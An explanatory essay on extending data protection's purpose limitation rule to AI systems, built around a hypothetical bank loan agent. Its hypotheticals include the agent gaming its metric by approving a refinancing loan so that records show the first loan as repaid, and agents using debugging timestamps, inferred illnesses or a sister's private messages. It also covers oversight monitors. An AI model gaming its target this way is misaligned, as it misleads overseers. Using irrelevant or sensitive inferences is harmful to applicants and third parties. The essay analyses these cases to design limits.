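# Purpose limitation as a way to bound what an AI system may reason about

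## What purpose limitation is, and what it would limit in an AI system

Purpose limitation is a rule of data protection law that bars an organization from collecting information for one purpose and then using it for an incompatible one. For example, a clinic that takes a patient's phone number to confirm appointments may not pass it to an insurance company to sell policies. The rule is in Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR, 2016), which requires that personal data be "collected for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not then processed "in a manner that is incompatible with those purposes". Research, statistics and archiving in the public interest count as compatible, given safeguards. The wording is almost unchanged from the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, which the GDPR replaced.

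The Article 29 Working Party, an independent European advisory body on privacy, explained the reasoning behind the rule in its *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013). People who share data usually expect certain uses, and honouring that expectation preserves trust. Without a limit, organizations drift into what the working party called "mission creep", using data well beyond the purposes for which they first gathered them. The working party also saw value in some reuse, which is why the law requires only that a new purpose be compatible with the old one, judged case by case. A companion rule in Article 5(1)(c), data minimisation, limits an organization to data that are adequate, relevant and necessary for its purpose.

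The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, and the member states settled their negotiating position in October 2026 while the European Parliament was still working on its own, as White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (2026). One amendment would affect purpose limitation by clarifying that further processing for scientific purposes is compatible with the original purpose, according to the law firm Matheson in *EDPB EDPS publish opinion on Digital Omnibus proposal*.

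Applying purpose limitation to an AI system would extend the legal rule in two ways. It could cover any fact, not only personal data. It would also apply within a single decision, limiting what the system takes in, weighs and pursues to reach an answer, whereas the legal rule binds the organization in charge and mostly governs whether data collected for one use can be put to another.

### Why a search uses whatever it finds

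The reason for such a limit is optimization, which means searching possible actions for the one that scores highest on some measure. Suppose a system has information I and a set of available actions A. It picks the action a in A with the largest E[S(a) | I], where S(a) is the score of a and E[S(a) | I] is its expected value given I. This expression doesn't distinguish information that designers meant the system to use from information that happened to be there. Likewise, the search selects whichever action in A has the highest expected score, whether or not anyone had that action in mind.

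Extra information never lowers an ideal optimizer's best expected score, because the optimizer can always ignore it. Real systems fall short of this ideal and sometimes learn from noise, but developers train them toward higher scores, which favours using any information that helps them predict.

Suppose a bank uses an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by acting through software tools) to decide loan applications. The agent's stated purpose is to judge whether the applicant can repay. The European Parliament's *Consumer credits* (2023) summarizes an EU directive, in application since 20 November 2026, that requires lenders to make much the same judgment about consumers, using relevant and accurate information on their income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances.

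Now suppose, with invented numbers, that the online form records the time of each application, which the bank's web developers keep for debugging. Among 100 applicants with the same income and debts, 80 apply by day and 95% of them would repay; 20 apply after midnight and 90% of them would repay. The bank breaks even when 92% of its loans are repaid. An agent without access to the timestamps approves everyone, because 94% of the whole group would repay, and it ends two repaid loans above break-even. An agent with access to them refuses the 20 night-time applicants. Of its 80 loans, 76 are repaid and it needs 73.6 to break even, so it ends 2.4 above. Its score is higher, but a fifth of the applicants have been refused loans because of when they applied.

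Using the timestamp could be defended, since it does predict repayment, but people worry that a strong search will find thousands of such regularities, many in combinations that no designer would have thought to forbid. They have the same worry about the means a search finds for reaching a goal. A list of prohibited items will always be incomplete. Purpose limitation would instead exclude by default anything that does not serve the stated purpose.

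### From a purpose to a set of limits

As a design for an AI system the proposal is a chain with five links:

1. State the decision purpose, an explicit account of what the decision is for.
2. Choose a target for it, the measurable quantity that the system will predict or maximize.
3. Admit only those inputs that are relevant to the purpose.
4. Forbid some considerations, meaning facts or reasons that affect the decision, whether they arrived as inputs or the system inferred them.
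5. Restrict the means by which the system may pursue the target.

The loan agent's purpose is to judge ability to repay, and its target might be the share of approved loans that the bank's records show as repaid. These already differ, and Goodhart's law (a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once it is optimized) gives reason to expect that optimization will widen the difference.

A mistake in one link of the chain affects the links after it. If the bank had written "support the lending business" as its purpose, an applicant's taste for expensive insurance would be relevant, and so would the odds that the applicant pays late and incurs fees. *Data protection and privacy risks* (2026), from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, warns that organizations may set purposes for AI agents too broadly, so as to cover every operation an agent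 might perform. A purpose that broad formally satisfies the first link, but the other four then exclude nothing.

### Three things that "bounding reasoning" can mean

Bounding what an AI system reasons about may mean limiting what it receives, what it uses, or what it tries to bring about. In the expression above, the first limit removes items from I. The second leaves I unchanged but requires that some of its contents not affect the choice. The third removes actions from A or changes the score S. The loan agent shows how much these limits differ.

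Purpose limitation can restrict what an AI system receives. In the loan example, the purpose would seem to rule out the applicant's posts on social networks. They might predict repayment, but the applicant wrote them for friends, and they are poor evidence of income or debts. The preamble to the EU directive excludes them outright, along with health data and other specially protected categories. A limit on inputs is comparatively easy to build and inspect, because the bank can leave the agent unconnected to social networks and an auditor can read the list of connections. The ICO considers a link to databases that an agent's task does not need to be one sign of a badly implemented system. It advises organizations to have a justifiable reason for each kind of access, and says that possible future usefulness does not qualify.

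*What it uses.* The agent needs the applicant's bank statement, which is the usual evidence of income and spending. Suppose the statement shows four payments to a cancer clinic, and the agent infers an illness and marks the applicant down. The statement was a permitted input, but the purpose would seem to rule out considering the illness, because the applicant supplied the statement to show income and spending. The ICO notes that an agent may infer and use specially protected data even when its purpose does not involve any.

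To catch this, an auditor has to work out whether the agent would have made the same decision if the four payments had gone to, say, a garage, which the list of connections alone can't show. The bank's wording of the purpose also matters a good deal, because a serious illness can cut a person's earnings. "Judge ability to repay" may therefore let the agent consider the diagnosis, while "judge ability to repay from income, expenses and existing debts" more plausibly rules it out.

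Purpose limitation could also restrict what an AI system tries to bring about. Suppose a borrower whom the agent approved last year is about to default and applies for a second loan. The agent grants one just large enough to cover the overdue instalments on the first, so the bank's records show the first loan as repaid and the score rises. The agent has used relevant financial data and has only approved a loan, which is its job. But it approved the loan to create evidence of repayment instead of judging whether the borrower could repay. The purpose would seem to rule this out, and neither a filter on inputs nor a ban on health inferences would prevent it.

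### Where the idea already exists

No established research programme studies purpose limitation as a bound on machine reasoning. Parts of the idea appear in literatures that have developed largely independently of each other.

*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) traces one older line of work to database security, where researchers attached allowed and prohibited purposes to stored data and enforced them by labelling the data and rewriting queries. It traces another to contextual integrity, a theory that privacy consists in information flowing appropriately for its social context, given the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared. The paper's own mechanism turns a user's current request into a short-lived certificate that narrows the set of tools an agent may use. Under a scheme like this, a request to assess one application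 could let the agent open the credit file but not use the email tool, even though it has general permission to send email.

Least privilege is a related principle from security engineering. In the version for AI agents in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), developers limit an agent's capabilities to the minimum its current task needs, adjust the limits as the task changes, and require explicit authorization for anything beyond them. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) describes a governance norm that fixes an AI system's permitted purposes and authority in advance and ranks the prohibitions above performance. Its technical form is an independent monitor that takes the system's state, a candidate action and a set of rules, and returns one of three verdicts: allow, hold or stop. A proposal in AI alignment, the field concerned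 with getting AI systems to do what people intend, is to constrain how a mind forms its plans instead of which goals it has.

These pieces cover the three senses unevenly. Most of them control what reaches a system or what leaves it, and do much less to control what happens in between. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* states that its certificate, which is evidence about one bounded action, does not prove that every later use of the returned data fits a privacy purpose. The three-verdict monitor would have similar trouble with the second loan. The rules allow loan approvals, but the reason for this one is wrong. The monitor would catch that only if someone had written a rule about refinancing or if the reason were visible in the system's state.

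### The hope and the doubt

The hope is that a stated purpose could limit a capable system without anyone first having to give it a complete and correct set of values. A bank knows fairly well what a loan decision is for, even if nobody can list everything a good decision-maker should care about.

The main doubt about purpose limitation is that, before an open-ended task begins, it is hard to write a purpose precise enough to exclude anything. A system capable enough to need the limit may also be able to infer the excluded facts from the ones it is allowed to use.

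The EU's AI Act relies on the organizations that deploy high-risk systems to identify privacy risks before deployment. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that it is difficult to specify in advance what personal data agents will process or for what purposes. The ICO also foresees agents that seek out new personal information without the person's knowledge, or use information for a purpose other than the one it was collected for.

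*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) gives everyday examples of how an assistant can infer sensitive information that users never disclosed. If a user declines an assistant's suggestion to go for a run, the assistant may learn something about the user's physical state. If a user often asks to have messages read aloud, the assistant can draw conclusions about the user's eyesight. Memory adds to the problem because an agent that keeps information across many interactions may later combine it in ways nobody foresaw when it was collected, which weakens the link between the data and their original purpose.

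The first half of the doubt is easier to answer for the loan agent, because a directive supplies its purpose and much of the list of proper inputs. The second half is still hard to answer, because the lender can hardly do without bank statements, and a few months of them can reveal a person's illnesses, religion, politics and family troubles.

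## Stating the purpose: the rule in data protection law

For about half a century, European governments have asked organizations to tie stored information to a purpose. The Article 29 Working Party recounts that in a 1973 resolution the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, asked that information in private-sector databanks be relevant to the purpose of storing it, and ruled out other uses without proper authorization. Under the test that grew out of this, an organization states a purpose, limits itself to the data necessary for that purpose, and checks whether any later use is compatible with it.

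### Specified, explicit and legitimate

A purpose is specified if the organization has decided on it by the time it collects the data, in enough detail for an outsider to tell which uses it covers. It is explicit if the organization has stated it so clearly that nobody can doubt what it means. It is legitimate only if it complies with the law as a whole, including employment and consumer law. A lender that announced a plan to sort applicants by religion would have a specified and explicit purpose but not a legitimate one.

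Purpose statements usually fail because they are too vague. According to *Purpose limitation clarity at last*, the law firm Hunton's commentary on the 2013 opinion, the Article 29 Working Party criticized four phrases common in privacy policies: "improving user's experience", "marketing purposes", "IT-security purposes" and "future research". "Marketing purposes" covers both showing a customer one advertisement and building a profile from ten years of the customer's purchases. An auditor with only that phrase to go on could hardly ever find a violation. The working party called specification a prerequisite for the other rules on data quality, since nobody can judge whether data are relevant, or how long to keep them, without knowing what they are for.

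A recent draft law on cookies has a better example. The Council of the EU, where member state governments negotiate legislation, wants to let websites measure their own audience without asking visitors for consent. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, the measurement must be anonymous and aggregated, and the site or its contractor must carry it out. Neither may pass the data to third parties, combine them with other data or use them for anything else. "Audience measurement" alone would be nearly as vague as "marketing purposes", so most of the limiting comes from the exclusions. Likewise, a purpose for the loan agent that names income, expenses and existing debts excludes more if it ends with "and nothing else".

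### Only the data that the purpose needs

Data minimisation is the second step. Article 25(2) of the EU regulation requires an organization to design its systems so that, by default, they process only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose. This applies to how much data the organization collects, how extensively it processes them, how long it stores them and who can access them. A bank that needs three months of statements to estimate an applicant's income should therefore not ask for three years, even if the longer record would slightly improve the estimate.

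In *Schrems v Meta* (C-446/21, 2024), the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems challenged Meta's use of personal data, including data obtained from other websites and apps, to target advertisements on Facebook. Almost any fact about people helps a little in predicting what they will buy. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, nonetheless held that data minimisation forbids a company to aggregate and analyse all the personal data it holds for targeted advertising, without any limit in time and without distinguishing between types of data. Usefulness for a stated purpose is therefore not enough to make data necessary, but an optimizer treats the two as the same.

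The case also concerned Schrems's statement at a public panel discussion that he is gay. The court held that this did not entitle Meta to process other data about his sexual orientation, obtained from outside its platform, to personalize advertisements. This rule would be demanding for an AI system, because permission to know one fact about a subject would not allow it to gather and use everything else on that subject.

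### When a second use is compatible

The GDPR permits a change of purpose only under narrow conditions, as Funta and Kohlenz (2026) note in an article on machine learning. The organization can go ahead if the person has consented to the new use or a suitable law provides for it. Otherwise it must weigh at least the five factors in Article 6(4).

Suppose the bank wants to take the statements that past applicants submitted and use them to train the next version of its loan agent. The factors would apply as follows:

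1. Any link between the two purposes. The link is close, since the bank collected the statements to judge repayment and would be training a model to do the same. The working party's view, as Hogan Lovells' *Compatibility test* reports it, is that a reuse becomes more problematic as the distance between the purposes grows.
2. The context of collection, and in particular the relationship between the person and the organization. What matters is what a reasonable applicant would expect. Many would expect a bank to learn from its past loans, though perhaps not by feeding every line of their statements to a model. They also had little choice about handing the statements over.
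3. The nature of the data. This counts against the bank, because payments to clinics, churches and political parties reveal things that the law specially protects.
4. The possible consequences for the people concerned. The bank has already decided their loans, so the direct effects are small. Still, models sometimes memorize parts of their training data, and some of these people will apply again.
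5. Safeguards. The bank could replace names with codes, reduce each payment to a broad category such as housing or food, and delete the copy after training.

The reuse probably passes with the safeguards but is doubtful without them. The regulation does not assign weights to the factors, so another lawyer could reasonably disagree. The reuse would probably fail if the bank instead wanted to train a model that picks customers for its life insurance salespeople. The data would be no more sensitive, but the purpose would be far from the original one and few applicants would expect it.

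The Court of Justice considered a similar reuse in *Digi* (C-77/21, 2022). Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, had copied customers' data into a test database in 2018 while dealing with a server fault. It still hadn't deleted the copy in 2019, when an ethical hacker got into it and told the company. The court asked whether there was a concrete, logical and sufficiently close link between the original purpose and the new one, and whether the new use stayed within what customers could legitimately expect. It thought that testing and repairing a system had such a link with providing the service customers had paid for, but left the final assessment to the Hungarian court. Keeping the database after the tests, however, breached a separate rule, storage limitation. The bank's reuse looks fairly safe by this standard, provided it deletes the training copy. It is harder to say how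 these rules apply to the trained model, because it still reflects what it learned from the statements after they are deleted.

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, and in 2025 Parliament added Article 8A to its version. The article keeps the five factors almost unchanged but also lists some purposes that count as compatible without any weighing, including research, statistics and processing that meets a condition in an annex. Ministers can extend the annex with Parliament's approval if they consider the processing necessary for certain public objectives. Fewer of these exemptions apply if the organization originally relied on consent. A list is easier for a machine to follow than five unweighted factors, but it gives less weight to what the person who supplied the data expected.

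### Why "assist the user" defeats the test

The test compares a use with a stated purpose, so it can be no stricter than that statement. For a general-purpose assistant, the natural statement is something like "assist the user", which allows almost any use.

Suppose someone connects an assistant to their email and asks it to find a cheaper loan. While searching for payslips, the assistant comes across messages from the user's sister about her divorce. It infers that the user may soon be supporting her and recommends a smaller loan, which may be good advice. If the stated purpose is "assist the user", the sister's messages were relevant, reading them was arguably necessary for the best answer, and using them did not change the purpose. The assistant therefore passes every step of the test, which gives the sister no protection.

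A narrower purpose for each request would help. "Find loan offers at a lower rate than the current one, using the user's payslips and loan agreement" would exclude the messages. But the organization running the assistant has to specify its purposes by the time it collects data, and it doesn't know what users will ask for. Users also don't know which steps their requests will lead to. A single request may need dozens of searches, each turning up information that could be relevant to the next.

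Developers of general-purpose models meet the problem earlier, when they gather training data. "To train a general-purpose model" describes clearly enough what they'll do with the data, but not what the model will be used for. The people who later build tools for tutoring, recruiting or debt collection on top of the model will decide that.

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, uses purpose differently from the GDPR. An AI system's "intended purpose" is the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as described in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. It helps to determine which duties apply. For example, a system intended for evaluating people's creditworthiness generally counts as high-risk. A company that gives an existing system a new purpose that makes it high-risk takes on the duties of a provider, whereas under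 the GDPR, processing data for an incompatible purpose is unlawful. The intended purpose describes what the provider designed and tested the system for, but it doesn't by itself limit which of an applicant's circumstances the system may weigh.

Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, criticize the Act for relying on a static purpose. An agent finds its own route to an objective by repeatedly reasoning, acting and observing the result, so its developer can't foresee the intermediate steps. This is a serious difficulty for the Act's related concept of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but less of one for a stated purpose as such. A client who hires an accountant to file a tax return can't foresee every step either, and the purpose still rules some of them out. However, since nobody can compare an agent's steps with the purpose in advance, a person or a system has to do so while the agent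 is working.

### What regulators have said about agents

Osmond and Jego also object to the ICO's warning that an agent's purposes may be too wide. They argue that an agent's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the tools it has permission to use strictly limit its purpose, so the purpose can't be too wide independently of its programming. If an agent reads more personal data than it needs, they blame the developer for failing to set up proper access controls.

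They are right to look for the fault in the engineering, and the ICO would probably agree, since its warning was about how organizations set purposes. But access controls can't replace a purpose. The assistant looking for a cheaper loan needs permission to search the mailbox, because the payslips are there, and the same permission lets it read the sister's messages. A system prompt can also be as vague as a privacy policy. The claim that prompts and tools strictly bound an agent's purpose is in some tension with the claim that its steps are inherently unforeseeable. If the steps are unforeseeable, the prompt and tools leave a great deal open, and a purpose would have to settle it.

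The most recent intervention by a regulator came from the Data Protection Commission in Ireland, where many large technology companies have their European headquarters. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (4 December 2026) said that connecting agents to email and direct messages gives them access to private data on an unprecedented scale. The Commission was particularly concerned about third parties, such as the sister, who probably have no idea that an agent is reading what they wrote.

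Several companies had planned to train models on data that agents extracted from private messages. The commission told them that this would not comply with the GDPR, and they committed not to do it. Several have also made commitments about specially protected data, such as health records. Talks on that and other issues continue.

Those commitments prevent data used to answer a user's request from also being used to improve a product. Purpose limitation has always addressed this kind of reuse, although the commission did not say which provisions of the GDPR the training would have breached. Its statement covered only training. Under the commitments, the sister's messages may not be used to train the next model, but the commission has left the question of whether they may influence today's loan advice to its continuing work on agents.

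### The proposed changes to the GDPR

While regulators apply the rule to agents, legislators are considering whether to loosen it. The Council's October 2026 position on the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's package of amendments, includes a new Article 88bis on AI. According to Cornelißen's summary, the article would let companies process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of their "legitimate interest", which requires no consent but obliges them to weigh their interest against those of the people concerned. Those people would keep a right to object. Sensitive data could be present only incidentally, and a company that found any would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the system's outputs and away from third parties.

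The Council had come close to dropping the article. In April its rotating presidency proposed leaving it out. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a working paper from that stage, gives two reasons: data protection authorities had already confirmed that AI developers can rely on legitimate interest, so the article would add nothing, and an article about one technology would not suit a law written to apply to all technologies.

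The privacy organization noyb, which Schrems founded, thinks the article would change a great deal. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls it "digital expropriation" and argues that companies could use personal data collected over decades, including old chats and social media posts, for any project with some AI component. noyb also argues that the safeguards the Council added only repeat duties that apply anyway. In its view, the law would assume that the company's interest prevails, whereas Cornelißen holds that interests would still have to be weighed.

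Even if noyb is right about the weighing, a company may still need a compatible purpose, which is a separate requirement from a lawful ground for processing. Under the older directive, the Article 29 Working Party insisted that an organization can't legitimize an incompatible use just by finding a new legal ground for it. On that view, a company with twenty-year-old chats would still have to show that training a model is compatible with the reason it first stored them, though courts might decide otherwise if a new article appeared to endorse such training. noyb's complaint about the phrase "in the context of AI" is stronger. AI is a technique that a company can use to detect tumours or to sell insurance, so the phrase is too vague to specify a purpose, just as "marketing purposes" is.

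Under the presidency's April draft, the amendment on scientific research would remove the need for any further compatibility test. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, had warned in March that the Commission's version, combined with its broad definition of research, could let companies develop commercial AI under rules meant for public-interest science. The Council's October position uses a definition based on principles, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Research organizations are still not satisfied. Science Europe's *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus* of 27 November asks for a definition based on the methods and nature of the work instead of its expected contribution to innovation.

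None of this is law yet. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position (noyb counts Germany among the position's supporters), and that the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. The Council and Parliament can negotiate a final text only after that.

### Extending the rule to models and inferences

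In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (2024), the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier propose instead to extend purpose limitation to trained models. The GDPR protects personal data, but anonymised training data, and models trained on them, may fall outside it. A model that researchers built for medicine could then be used to score insurance customers or screen job applicants without anyone transferring personal data. Under the proposal, whoever trains a model would have to state its purpose, and nobody could use the model for anything else.

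Suppose the bank sells its loan model to a company that screens tenants for landlords. The applicants' statements never leave the bank, so the compatibility test may not apply. If a purpose were attached to the model itself, the sale would be a change of purpose and the company could not use the model. This works well for a model with one job. For a general-purpose model, the developer would have to write a purpose as broad as "assist the user", or list permitted uses and find a way to enforce the list against everyone with a copy. The proposal also limits only which tasks a model may perform, so a loan model used for loans, as intended, could still score an applicant lower for having cancer.

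Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who work on law and technology ethics at Oxford, address that case in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). They argue that data protection law does much more to control the data that go into an analysis than the conclusions that come out of it, although the conclusions often do the harm. Their proposed right covers "high-risk" inferences: those that threaten privacy or reputation, or that are hard to verify and yet feed into important decisions. Before drawing one, an organization would have to justify three things:

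- why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
- why the inference is acceptable and relevant for the purpose or decision at hand;
- whether the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable.

The person affected could then challenge the inference after it was made. If the bank inferred illness from the four payments to a cancer clinic on the applicant's statement, it would have to defend looking for signs of illness in payments it had asked to see as evidence of spending. It would also have to explain why illness should count in a loan decision, though some laws settle such questions by barring particular inputs from particular decisions. Finally, it would have to show that the payments are good evidence of the applicant's illness, since the applicant might have been paying for a parent's treatment.

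Of the proposals here, this comes closest to limiting what a system considers within a single decision. But it depends on the bank knowing which inferences its agent draws. A model can learn that certain payment patterns are associated with missed instalments, and lower the applicant's score accordingly, without producing the conclusion "this person is ill" anywhere the bank could find and justify it.

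### Does a stated purpose get in the way of learning?

In *Incompatible* (2017), the Israeli law professor Tal Zarsky argued that purpose limitation cannot work with large-scale data analysis. The rule requires an organization to name its uses of data when it collects the data, but much of the value of big data lies in uses that neither the organization nor the people concerned imagined at that time. Zarsky predicted that organizations would either obey the rule, making analysis in Europe less efficient and less innovative, or disobey it, making the rule irrelevant. Zarsky doubted that people would get much more privacy in exchange.

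In the example of the loan applications sent after midnight, nobody would have listed "predicting repayment from the time of day" as a purpose of a debugging log. By forbidding that use, the bank gives up a small but real improvement in its score.

The GDPR leaves some room for such discoveries, because it treats statistics as a compatible purpose. Under recital 162 of its preamble, however, organizations may not use the statistical results to support decisions about particular people. The bank could find out that night-time applicants repay less often and publish the figure, but it couldn't refuse anyone a loan because of it. This exemption does little to address Zarsky's concern, since businesses mostly want patterns in order to act on them. But it is a useful precedent for bounding an AI system's reasoning, because it separates learning a regularity from applying it to a person.

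Mireille Hildebrandt, a legal scholar and philosopher, gave a more favourable account of the rule in *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self* (2019). Machine learning depends on design choices, such as which data to use and how to measure success. These choices involve trade-offs, and together they determine whether a model's reported accuracy means anything for the real problem. A developer needs a purpose to make them well, so Hildebrandt treats purpose limitation as part of sound research method. A search without a purpose is prone to false discoveries. If the bank tested 1,000 meaningless features of its applications, each at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about 50 would look predictive by chance.

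This answers the claim that stating a purpose is foreign to machine learning, but it answers only part of Zarsky's complaint. A bank that reuses old data can state its second purpose as carefully as its first, and it can test its findings on fresh data to weed out those that arose by chance. General-purpose models are also a difficulty for Hildebrandt's position, since developers train them on text gathered for no particular task and they do well on many tasks. Her argument is stronger when somebody uses such a model for a specific purpose. Good results in mathematics or programming give a bank little reason to trust a model with loans, so the bank still has to decide what a good loan decision is and find a way to measure whether the model makes good ones.

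## Measuring the purpose: whether the target stands for what was meant

A bank can state its purpose as "judge ability to repay", but its records contain only the dates and amounts of payments. To train or score its agent, the bank has to pick a quantity from those records as the target and hope that it measures ability to repay. Psychologists faced this problem long before computer scientists did, because they wanted to test for qualities such as intelligence and anxiety.

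### Construct validity and its two faults

A construct is a quality that nobody can observe directly, so people infer it from things they can observe. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the construct. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explained that it matters when a test is supposed to reveal a quality that has no accepted measure, because comparing the scores with a single outcome can't settle whether the test works. An employer who uses a test with blocks only because the scores predict something useful may not care what the test measures.

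Cronbach and Meehl proposed checking such a measure against a network of expected relationships. Suppose a psychologist believes a test measures proneness to anxiety. Students with high scores should sweat more when someone tells them they have failed an exam, and people who know them should find them tense. If the scores also correlated with social class and career aims, the test might be measuring academic ambition instead.

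Validity on this account is a matter of degree, and researchers can sometimes put rough bounds on it. For example, a test might be meant to measure creativity, defined as something independent of knowledge. If its scores have a correlation of 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, at least 16% of their reliable variation (0.40 squared) has nothing to do with creativity. If they also have a correlation of 0.60 with success on a practical puzzle that takes some creativity, then tentatively at least 36% of that variation reflects creativity. The true share would then be between 36% and 84%, which is a wide range but more informative than calling the test "valid".

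Samuel Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, described two ways a measure can go wrong. It can leave out part of the construct (construct underrepresentation). It can also respond to something outside the construct (construct-irrelevant variance). For example, a test of subject knowledge that demands a lot of reading gives poor readers scores that are too low. Messick thought every assessment has both faults.

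The loan agent's target, the share of approved loans that the bank's records show as repaid, has both problems. It leaves out how the borrower managed to repay, so someone who kept up the instalments by falling behind on the rent counts as a success. It is also affected by things other than the borrower's finances, such as a parent's help with the payments.

### An irrelevant fact inside the target

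Construct-irrelevant variance in the target breaches purpose limitation in a way that limiting the inputs can't prevent. Suppose the bank sends payment reminders only to customers with a salary, because it knows their payday. The reminders prevent some missed instalments, so salaried borrowers repay more often than equally solvent borrowers who are self-employed. The bank gives the agent only income, expenses and existing debts as inputs, but the agent can tell from the income data who has a salary, and it learns to favour those applicants more than their finances justify. The reminders therefore affect its decisions through the target, even though every input is relevant and the list of reminders isn't one of them.

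Let the target be T = G + e, where G is what the bank meant and e is everything else that affects the target. An ideal predictor with inputs X estimates E[T | X] = E[G | X] + E[e | X]. After some inputs are removed, the second term still distorts the ranking of applicants as long as the remaining inputs carry any information about e. The bank could hide whether an applicant has a salary, but this would also remove real evidence of ability to repay. T would still include e, so predicting e would still raise the bank's measured accuracy.

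### Health need measured by health cost

Hospitals and insurers in the United States use commercial algorithms to choose patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra help such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the inputs, outputs and objective of one widely used algorithm, information that outsiders rarely get to see.

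The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict the cost of the patient's care the following year. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for the programme, and doctors considered the programme for those above the 55th. The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their health, using diagnoses, laboratory results and blood pressure from their medical records.

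Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally healthy. In the simulation, the Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

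The algorithm predicted its target, cost, well. Black and White patients with the same score later had roughly the same costs. At the median score, these were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that Black patients had more trouble getting care, trusted the health system less, or faced discrimination from doctors. Cost therefore reflected access to care as well as need, and leaving race out of the inputs did not prevent this.

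To see how much the target mattered, the researchers trained three new algorithms, again without race, that differed only in what they predicted. The results are for the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

| Target | Black patients in the group | Share of all costs captured | Share of active chronic conditions captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
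| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three targets are defensible and their predictions are highly correlated, yet the Black share of the group nearly doubles from the first to the last. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health with cost. With the same inputs and training process, the new target cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

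This is strong evidence that the target caused most of the bias. The number of chronic conditions is still an imperfect target, since patients who rarely see a doctor probably have undiagnosed illnesses. The study also assumes, as the health systems do, that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from the programme.

The manufacturer had a reasonable defence. The programme was partly meant to save money, as Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge. If the purpose is to reduce spending, access to care is relevant, because people who can't get care don't run up bills. Messick warned that deciding what counts as irrelevant is contentious. Skill in explaining mathematics is arguably irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs in a test of the broader "mathematical power" that American teachers' standards describe. Because relevance depends on the purpose, almost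 any target looks valid when the purpose is vague.

### Checking a target before using it

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that many harms from computer systems come from treating a construct and its measure as the same thing. They recommend writing down a measurement model, which states how the construct is supposed to produce the observable data, and then testing its assumptions. They distinguish seven aspects of construct validity. For the loan agent's target, they lead to questions like these:

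- *Face validity:* do the results look plausible to someone who knows lending?
- *Content validity:* does the target cover all of ability to repay, and nothing else?
- *Convergent validity:* does it agree with other measures of ability to repay that people have already validated?
- *Discriminant validity:* does it follow something it shouldn't, such as who received reminders?
- *Predictive validity:* does it predict related facts that played no part in it, such as whether the borrower keeps up with the rent?
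- *Hypothesis validity:* does it fit what researchers already believe about ability to repay, for example that losing a job reduces it?
- *Consequential validity:* what happens to applicants, and to lending, once the bank acts on it?

Health cost looks plausible enough as a measure of need that it would probably pass a quick inspection. Jacobs and Wallach find that it has poor discriminant validity, because so few of the selected patients were Black although Black Americans are in worse health on average. It also has poor predictive validity, because Black and White patients with equal predicted costs were not equally healthy. Both checks require data from outside the algorithm, and a developer who looked only at how well the algorithm predicted costs would have missed the problem.

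A simpler check is whether the measure is reliable, meaning that it gives the same answer when the construct hasn't changed. The UK's Universal Credit benefits system measured income over a month that began when the person submitted a claim. Human Rights Watch reported that a claimant who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month. A loan agent reading bank statements could make the same mistake in the applicant's favour. Recalculating the income with the month starting on a different date would expose the error.

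Measures can agree because they share a fault, so their agreement doesn't show that they capture what was meant. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It defines reoffending as a new arrest, so it misses crimes that don't lead to an arrest and counts false arrests. Other tools based on arrests have the same fault, so their scores would probably agree with those from COMPAS.

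### The case against predictive optimization

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) doubt that redesigning such systems can fix them. They define predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict future outcomes for individuals and making decisions about those individuals based on the predictions. They collected 47 possible examples from 387 reports, articles and web pages, and closely examined eight, including the health-cost algorithm and the lender Upstart. They say Upstart claims to assess creditworthiness but predicts repayment or future salary.

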